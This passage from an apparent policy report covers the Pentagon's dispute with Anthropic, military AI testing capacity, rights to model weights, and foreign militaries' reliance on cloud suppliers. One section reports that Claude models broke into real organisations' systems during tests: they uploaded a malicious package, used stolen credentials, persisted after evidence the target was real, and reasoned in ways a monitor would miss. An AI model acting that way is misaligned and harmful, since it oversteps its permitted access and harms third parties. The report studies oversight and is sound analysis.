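| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' work on them | Upheld in Washington; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

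Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Judge Rita Lin thought this proved little because by then her injunction was blocking most of the sanctions. Anthropic has since said that the designation cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is a stronger claim than the forecast it gave Lin, and outsiders can't easily check it.

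### Two laws against sabotage

Congress wrote the older law, § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that enemies could use the global electronics industry to get counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions listed foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements" as the likely culprits. The Pentagon had never applied the label to an American company before Anthropic.

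Congress left out the usual procedure for barring a supplier because a foreign spy agency has no right to a hearing before it loses an American contract, and it required other checks instead. The defense secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that no less intrusive measure would reduce the risk. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

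Congress passed the newer law, which includes § 4713, in 2018, a year after banning the Russian company Kaspersky's software from federal systems. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it rarely used. It covers threats from "any person", while the 2010 law requires an adversary, and its list of harmful acts includes "manipulate". Challenges to decisions under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts over two letters it received on the same day.

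### The California rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic twice, provisionally on 26 March and finally on 27 August. She did not rule on the dispute over usage limits. She wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a more willing supplier, and that the case concerned the government's actions beyond that. Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Hegseth's would have barred a company from defense work because its customer service chatbot ran on Claude. One outside brief called the measures "attempted corporate murder", and Lin wrote that they might not be murder but would cripple Anthropic.

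Judge Lin's main finding in August was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the sanctions, and the government could then defend itself by proving that it would have imposed them anyway. Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". In a four-page memo that was the government's entire stated case for the designation, Emil Michael attributed the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two limits for about two years without recording any such risk. The day after the designation was dated, Michael emailed the company about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

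The government's lawyers answered that the refusal alone would have led to the same result. But they had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever it signed, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. If she is right, the sanctions make little sense as punishment under Feaver's theory, in which a penalty deters shirking only if the agent can avoid it by complying. However, Hegseth had explicitly tied his threat to Anthropic's signature on 24 February, which is evidence against her reading.

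Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the government acted. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable Claude during an operation. The warning was false, and Anthropic could have corrected it in one letter. Michael repeated it in a sworn declaration in March but omitted it from his next one a week later. By the summer the government was relying on the possibility that Anthropic would "poison" an update.

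Lin held that Congress had aimed the 2010 law at covert acts, and that a company openly insisting on a contract term is not acting covertly. The Pentagon had also skipped the law's safeguards. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none of the letters discussed a less intrusive measure. The assessment of whether Anthropic was a threat to the nation came from Michael, who was negotiating the disputed contract with the company at the time, instead of from the intelligence official the regulations specify.

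Lin ruled against Anthropic on one point, finding that it had not shown that a president lacks the power to tell agencies to stop using a product. A similar order might therefore survive if there were no evidence of retaliation.

### The Washington rulings

In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that they already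 saw Anthropic's refusal as the reason for the designation, which left less room for a finding that the Pentagon was punishing speech.

At the hearing on 19 May, Rao said of the technology, "This is a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that the model would still be "unpredictable" (both quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Michael had also warned in his memo of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". But the government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. If opacity is the problem, it also applies to OpenAI's and Google's models, so singling out Anthropic requires a further reason to distrust the company. The judges disagreed about whether an open refusal is such a reason.

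On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, even without a bad motive. Anthropic had shown that it can't turn Claude off remotely. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models that are never updated.

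This argument is better than the one about a switch, because Anthropic's real leverage lay in the next model. It is harder to reconcile with the California finding that the two limits were purely contractual. Reuters quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", but a contract clause can't shut a model down, so the majority must mean that Anthropic might train its limits into a later version.

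The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every way each contractor might use Claude. It rejected the First Amendment claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential term, not because the company supported regulating AI. The majority also thought the need for speed excused the Pentagon from giving advance notice. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. But the company later replied, Hegseth rejected its reply on 3 June, and Katsas concluded that an earlier chance to object would have changed nothing.

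The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months, as Anthropic stressed. Lin had also relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August ruling on the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, in which the court refused to assume that a hearing before the government's decision would have made no difference.

Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read "manipulate" to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion. She argued that Congress never meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes Henderson as arguing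 that Anthropic did meet the definition, apparently because of a missing "not".

Her reading fits the list better. The majority can fairly argue that Congress deliberately chose broader words in 2018 than in 2010. But every developer shapes its model through training, and OpenAI runs filters on its Pentagon system that can block requests. Under the majority's definition, the Pentagon could designate OpenAI a supply chain risk if it objected to those filters. Suppliers would then depend on the secretary's good judgement and whatever review the courts are willing to conduct.

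### How both outcomes can stand

The two designations rest on statutes that define supply chain risk differently, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review decisions under the 2018 law. Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower 2010 definition. In practice, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may still use it, and defense contractors may buy it for their other business.

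The findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because of the company's refusal. Hegseth recorded both decisions on the same date. Lin had more to consider, since her case included the two social media posts, which referred to arrogance and "Leftwing nut jobs". It's possible that the government punished speech with one measure and protected its supply chain with the other, although the Pentagon prepared both designations together.

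The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases. The designation remains in force until the court decides.

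### Replacing Claude

Punishing Anthropic disrupted some government offices more than others, depending on what they used Claude for. Civilian agencies mostly switched it off within days. The Department of Health and Human Services was already disabling access on 2 March when it told staff to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. One contractor with a multimillion-dollar annual Anthropic contract moved a service for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model.

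The Pentagon had a harder time moving off Claude, because it was about to go to war with Iran and had Claude on its classified networks. The government needed Anthropic's cooperation while it was punishing the company, which explains Trump's threat to prosecute Anthropic if it failed to help. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline passed at the start of September. By Michael's figure, about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved that month. The Pentagon expected to finish by October, so it appears to have missed the deadline by a few weeks.

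Michael's figure measures how much work moved, not how well ChatGPT and Grok, the replacements in Maven, do it. In October, Toh and Mullins still had doubts about the replacements' performance.

Other parts of the government returned to Anthropic within weeks. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had just labelled the company a danger to its systems. Lin took this as evidence that nobody really feared sabotage. It also suggests that officials found it easier to replace the version of Claude they had than to go without the next model.

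The Pentagon is in a stronger position now because it has paid most of the cost of switching and has several suppliers on its classified networks. This raises s in the formula for shirking. A threat to drop the next developer that refuses a contract term would be more believable than the one Hegseth made in February.

### How far the government may go

If both rulings survive, the government can drop a supplier that refuses a contract term, and can keep its products out of the Pentagon's systems even if the company acted openly and in good faith. It cannot bar a company from all federal work in retaliation for criticism, or order unrelated businesses to boycott it. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, although they would not agree to an injunction against it. Neither court had to decide whether Hegseth could use the Defense Production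 Act, because he never carried out his threat to do so.

Joel Thayer of AFPI, the think tank that backed the Pentagon, agrees with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. But he thinks she gave too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier it relies on in war.

Lin's ruling also bears on whether a developer resembles a soldier. Courts let the government restrict its employees' speech more than the public's, and they have extended that rule to contractors when the government is deciding whether to hire or drop them. Officers have even less freedom, since military law makes it an offence for them to use contemptuous words about the president. The government wanted the court to apply the contractor rule to Anthropic. Lin held that it did not apply, because a ban across every agency and a boycott by private companies go far beyond managing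 a contract, and that the government would have lost under it anyway. On her view, a developer is the government's agent for the purposes of the contract and an ordinary member of the public for everything else, so civilians can discipline it much as they would an officer only within the scope of the contract.

### Effects on other suppliers

The documented harm fell mostly on companies that had built Claude into their own products and had not refused the Pentagon anything. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the sanctions. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some had to re-engineer what they sold to the Pentagon. The associations have an interest in the outcome and named no companies, but they were describing things that had already happened.

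Some of the harm came from uncertainty about what the government had banned. At the March hearing, the government's lawyers agreed that contractors could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. They also agreed that, under the 2010 law, a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. The ban they described was far narrower than the one Hegseth had posted. Yet after the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Cautious companies may stop using them even though no law requires it.

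Claims about the effect on other AI developers are still mostly predictions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. Employees of rival AI companies told Lin that the sanctions would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. In theory, penalizing honest refusals drives away the firms a government should most want to keep. So far developers have kept signing contracts. It is much harder to tell whether they have become quieter, because a company that keeps an objection to itself leaves no public record.

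## What the Pentagon can check for itself

Government lawyers argued in Anthropic's case that the Pentagon cannot evaluate an AI model as it would a piece of hardware. If so, the same is true of the models the Pentagon kept. How much the Pentagon can learn about a model depends on how many qualified people it employs and what its suppliers must let them see. In 2025 an Army reviewer found that the service could see very little of a system it had already tried in the field.

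### The Army's review of NGC2

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is a planned Army battlefield network that would gather data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles for commanders, much as the Army had wanted the Future Combat Systems network to do. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, which makes drones and military software, a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril said a version was working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

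Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, reviewed the security of the NGC2 prototype in a memo of 5 September 2025. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), he warned that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had never assessed for security. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an enemy could probably get in and stay undetected. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes his complaint of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process".

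The missing log matters for civilian control as well as security, because neither the Army nor anyone above it could reconstruct who had seen a piece of intelligence or what they had done with it.

Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. That may well be true, since the flaws the memo counted were in other companies' applications, but it doesn't answer the complaints about access and logging. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. Collins (2025) reported that the Army had done this with the developer.

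Garciga has a point, since an early prototype is the right place to find such faults, and an Army official found them and described them bluntly within months of the contract. In Future Combat Systems, by contrast, Boeing helped run the tests of its own work. But the public learned of the faults in the prototype only because reporters obtained the memo, and it has only the Army's and the companies' word that the faults were fixed.

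The Army has since described much closer checks. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), an official said every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. During one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and isolated it while investigators examined it. This is an improvement, though by then the Army had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors to monitor.

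The Army also gave up one useful source of information. Two divisions had been testing rival versions of NGC2, from Anduril and Lockheed Martin, which let it compare how the two companies handled the same job. In mid-2026 it chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, with Lockheed Martin helping to put Anduril's product into use (DefenseScoop, 2026). GAO found that the Army had limited knowledge of the programme's long-term costs and no detailed schedule showing which units would get the system when. Army leaders argue in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that moving too slowly is the greater danger.

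### The independent testing office

Chiulli worked for the service that wanted NGC2. Congress had recognized the problem with such arrangements in 1983, when it created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to advise the defense secretary on weapons testing. It did so because the armed services seemed to be testing their weapons inadequately and Congress was not getting the information it needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The services still run most tests, while the testing office reviews their plans and results and gives a second opinion. POGO's *Fact Sheet* distinguishes operational testing, which examines whether a weapon will be useful in combat, from testing whether it meets its technical specifications. The first Maven software, which special operators in Somalia disconnected,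 shows why operational testing matters for AI.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, 2025). He expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk. His memo also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

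GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counted the office's authorised civilian posts, which were somewhat more numerous than its actual civilian staff:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
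| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Warren wrote that the cut would lead to service members' deaths and waste money. But former officials interviewed for Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) expected that it would weaken second opinions and might not affect safety.

GAO's audit a year later supports the worry about second opinions. The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes to oversee, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, although GAO says several factors contributed. One programme that came off the list was the Army's planned replacement for some of its Black Hawk helicopters. The new list was dated five days before the Pentagon answered questions from Congress about the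 cuts, which led Senator Elizabeth Warren's office to suspect that the answer was "purposely inaccurate".

Hegseth was right that the office repeated work the services already did, but any second opinion repeats some work. The staff GAO interviewed had reason to dislike the cuts, so their account deserves some skepticism. Still, by January 2026 the office had grown by half from its reduced size and regained nearly all of its cyber posts, which suggests that the first cut went too deep. In the formula for shirking, overstretched inspectors lower d. Inspectors who don't know the kind of weapon they are judging may also blame good work, which raises e.

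Even at full strength, the office might oversee little of the Pentagon's AI. It must oversee the most expensive acquisition programmes and any others that its director or the defense secretary designates. The 2025 agreements with AI developers, even at their maximum value, fell well below the usual cost threshold. The office's staff also feared that the services might use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of such programmes.

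### Rights to code, data and weights

Inspectors also need permission to examine the software. Under the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing rules, that depends largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all the development, it can generally use, change and share the software as it likes. It gets much narrower rights if the company paid, and it usually buys commercial products on the company's standard licence. Developers trained their large models with private money, so the Pentagon has to negotiate for any broader rights.

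For conventional software, the main thing to ask for is the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Reviewers can scan the code for known kinds of flaw, as the Army now does for NGC2. They learn little from the source code of a large language model, because the program that runs the model is fairly ordinary and the model's behaviour comes from its weights. Nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, so testers have to experiment, and their access determines which experiments they can run.

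| What the Pentagon gets | What its testers can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model that the company hosts | Measure errors and refusals | Knowing that the company has not changed the model since the test |
| A fixed copy on government servers, with the weights locked | Repeat tests on a model that stays the same | Looking inside the model or altering it |
| The weights, with the right to modify them | Study the model's internal activity, retrain it and keep it if the company leaves | Tracing a behaviour back to its source in training |
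| The weights, training data and training code | Search for the source of a behaviour and train a successor | Any guarantee of finding that source |

The rights to modify and keep a model matter most in a dispute over usage limits. With the weights and permission to change them, officials could try to remove a trained refusal themselves, if they had the staff and computing power. They could also keep using the model after the developer withdrew.

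A fixed copy goes out of date, and testers must start again with each new version. Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models leaves them little time to do so.

The Pentagon will probably find it easier to win rights to its own records. If it keeps logs of what officers asked and what the model answered, it can put the same questions to a rival's model and compare the answers. If those logs are stored in the supplier's format on the supplier's platform, even a department full of experts will struggle to make that comparison.

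### What developers know about their own models

Anthropic has everything in the last row of the table, as well as some of the world's leading specialists, and it still misjudged its own models. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

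Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company accepted this. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with edited evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

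Anthropic also miscounted, because its first search, of about 141,000 records of test runs, missed a fourth break-in. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator that is now investigating. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other incidents as serious, but Claude is not fully reliable at reviewing Claude's behavior. One of the company's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated.

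Audits before release had not revealed behaviour this severe, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training data. In a recreation of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Because the recreation really was a simulation, Anthropic is cautious about applying those rates to the real world.

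This is the company's own account, but it is harsher than the first one, which makes it easier to believe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also caught one of these failures in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

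Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that its commercial safeguards would give further protection. This is little reassurance to the armed forces, because some military users do want a model to attack computer systems and the Pentagon has asked developers for models with fewer safeguards. The Pentagon would therefore have to test for recklessness under its own conditions.

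Principal-agent theory assumes that the agent knows what it is doing and may hide it. In July Anthropic gave the public a sincere explanation that was wrong. An official who relied on it would have been misled for weeks even though the company was not shirking, and no penalty would have produced a better answer sooner. The Pentagon needs people who can run such experiments themselves, because demanding more reports can't fix errors that developers haven't noticed. The Bell Report made a similar argument for keeping scientists in government.

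### The cryptographic weaknesses

The National Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the strongest AI models, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). It claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. Yet on 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

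Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it about what to disclose and when. VandeHei reports that the private talks began in the summer and that Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their statement and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

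The companies reported on themselves, which neither of the theory's two kinds of monitoring, police patrols and fire alarms, describes well. Officials could not have found the weaknesses by inspecting products on sale, because the models were unreleased, and no outsider was in a position to complain. The companies had good reason to report, since their own systems rely on the same encryption, which they now plan to replace in the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in June Donald Trump gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys in their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. The NSA has since told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up immediately.

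The NSA's experts were valuable even though they apparently did not make the discovery, because a mathematical attack is usually much easier to check than to find. A competent agency can confirm a company's claim quickly and judge how urgent it is. A company's claim that its model picks out targets reliably is much harder to confirm, and the Pentagon has no agency comparable to the NSA for that job.

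Almost nobody outside the government and the companies can check any of this. Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the civilian agency that sets encryption standards named no algorithms in its one statement, and that the experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Others have had to guess from clues in the NSA's guidance. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the result was a week of mixed messages that confused even security experts. Keeping the details secret for a while is defensible because they would help attackers.

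Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew. If it had found the weaknesses earlier and kept them for its own use, the country lost time for an orderly replacement. There is no public evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could know. But even a state with its own experts has a problem of control, because the president and Congress depend on the NSA to tell them what it knows. VandeHei writes that the agency already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public realises, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of how officials handled the encryption problem.

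### Executives in uniform

The Army has tried to bring outside experts into its ranks. In June 2025 it created Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit for senior technology executives, who advise Army leaders part-time. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) describes the unit's purpose as fusing technical expertise with military innovation. The Army commissioned the first four members directly as lieutenant colonels, a rank that career officers usually take more than fifteen years to reach. They included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta and, as Computer Weekly reported, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, which received its first Pentagon agreement the same month. Three more joined in June 2026, among them the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare. By then the Army had cut about a year from the process of directly commissioning civilians, according to DefenseScoop's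 *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026).

Critics object that these officers advise a customer of their own companies. Those companies hold billions of dollars in defense contracts, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the first four would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Pentagon. Part of their job is to advise the Army on buying more commercial technology, according to The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits*. The Bell Report warned against this kind of double role.

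The Army's spokesman, Colonel Dave Butler, answered that there was "plenty of precedent" for such programmes. The armed forces do commission doctors and lawyers directly, but those officers rarely sell anything to their own service. A closer precedent is William Knudsen, who resigned as president of General Motors in 1940 and became a lieutenant general in 1942 to speed up war production.

By Huntington's standards, the executives bring expertise into the officer corps without the responsibility that makes it safe to rely on, because they serve two clients. Detachment 201 could also lead the Army to absorb the technology industry's outlook, a mild form of the subjective control that Huntington feared. Seven part-time advisers are unlikely to have that much influence, but the Army's leaders hear from them regularly, and the Army has no matching unit for sceptics of the industry's products.

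The executives also can't help much with monitoring, because they advise on adopting technology and the Pentagon is short of people who test it. A Palantir officer would also have a conflict of interest when inspecting Palantir's software or a competitor's. Requiring the executives to leave their companies first, as Knudsen did, would remove the conflict, but their knowledge would be out of date within a year or two, and most of them probably wouldn't volunteer.

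## Armies that depend on foreign firms: Israel, Ukraine and Britain

The US government can sanction its AI suppliers, pass laws that bind them or bring their executives into the military because the companies are American. Most other governments buy from the same companies but can do very little of this. They have a contract with a supplier based in another country, whose laws it must follow. Sometimes the supplier's servers are in a third country with its own laws.

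### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, intercepts communications much as the National Security Agency does. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that it was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a meeting in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure had room for those of millions of people.

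An Associated Press investigation, summarised by SecurityWeek, found that the military also used Microsoft's AI, through Azure, to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. The military then checked the results against its own AI targeting systems.

The evidence for what the unit did with the archive is weaker than the evidence that it used Azure. Leaked Microsoft documents showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, but not how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three unnamed intelligence sources said the archive had helped to plan air strikes in Gaza, while others said it had saved Israeli lives. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statements.

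In May 2025, after an earlier investigation that included interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had broken its terms of service. It admitted that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own machines or in clouds that other companies run. The phone calls were on Microsoft's servers, but the company interpreted its promise of privacy to mean that it could not open a customer's data, even to investigate that customer.

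Microsoft kept the same promise in the second review. Outside lawyers examined its accounts, internal documents and messages, and never looked at the recordings. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get. This was fire-alarm monitoring, in which reporters and insiders raised the alarm. Both reviews relied on the company's own records, and the second probably succeeded because the press had by then told the investigators what to look for.

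On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI subscriptions. The rest of its business with the Israeli military continued. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure* complains that the company never disclosed which services it had stopped.

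Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, report that Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, before the decision. Intelligence sources told them that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, reports that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and that the army's operations had suffered no damage. The officials had an obvious reason to say this, but it is plausible because the unit had seven weeks' warning.

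In this case Microsoft monitored and punished the armed forces. It could afford to, since it had expected only hundreds of millions of dollars from the unit over five years. But the penalty was light because this time the army was the side that had an alternative. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but probably did little to reduce it overall.

### Microsoft's trouble with its own branch

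Microsoft's head office also seems to have struggled to find out what its Israeli staff knew. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that a team from abroad had investigated whether the local managers had been open about how the defense ministry used Microsoft's systems. The country manager and several governance managers left, and Microsoft put the branch under its French office. Microsoft declined to comment.

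Microsoft's staff on the project may have had loyalties or legal duties to both sides. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that some of them were veterans of Unit 8200, which made the work "much easier". An employee with an Israeli security clearance may also be forbidden to tell head office what they have seen. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company will look more closely at how it manages clearances in some foreign countries, set up an anonymous channel for staff concerns, and review national security contracts more strictly before signing. The cleared engineers OpenAI relies on to monitor the Pentagon's use of its models could face the same restriction.

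### A contract that forbids the supplier to object

Israel had already dealt with this risk in its contract with two of Microsoft's competitors. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including the military. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a +972 investigation republished by The Wire and based on leaked Finance Ministry documents, reported that the contract bars both companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaks their terms of service. The only exceptions are if Israel breaks Israeli law, infringes copyright or resells the technology. A company that cut Israel off would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties.

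This is very close to an "any lawful use" term, and Israel obtained it more than four years before Pete Hegseth ordered one for the Pentagon. Israeli officials had an advantage because they asked before they depended on either company, while two suppliers still wanted the contract. The companies reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to agree.

Israeli officials knew that a contract can't stop a foreign court from giving a supplier orders. According to the leaked documents, if a foreign authority obtained Israeli data and forbade the company to say so, the company had to signal which country was involved by paying Israel a sum based on that country's telephone code. For the United States, whose code is 1, the payment would be 1,000 shekels. The officials noted that this demand "might collide" with American law. Google and Amazon denied evading legal orders but didn't say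 whether they had ever used the payment code, and Israel's Finance Ministry rejected as baseless the suggestion that it makes companies break the law. The two companies also promised to build data centers in Israel, which reduces the reach of foreign regulators.

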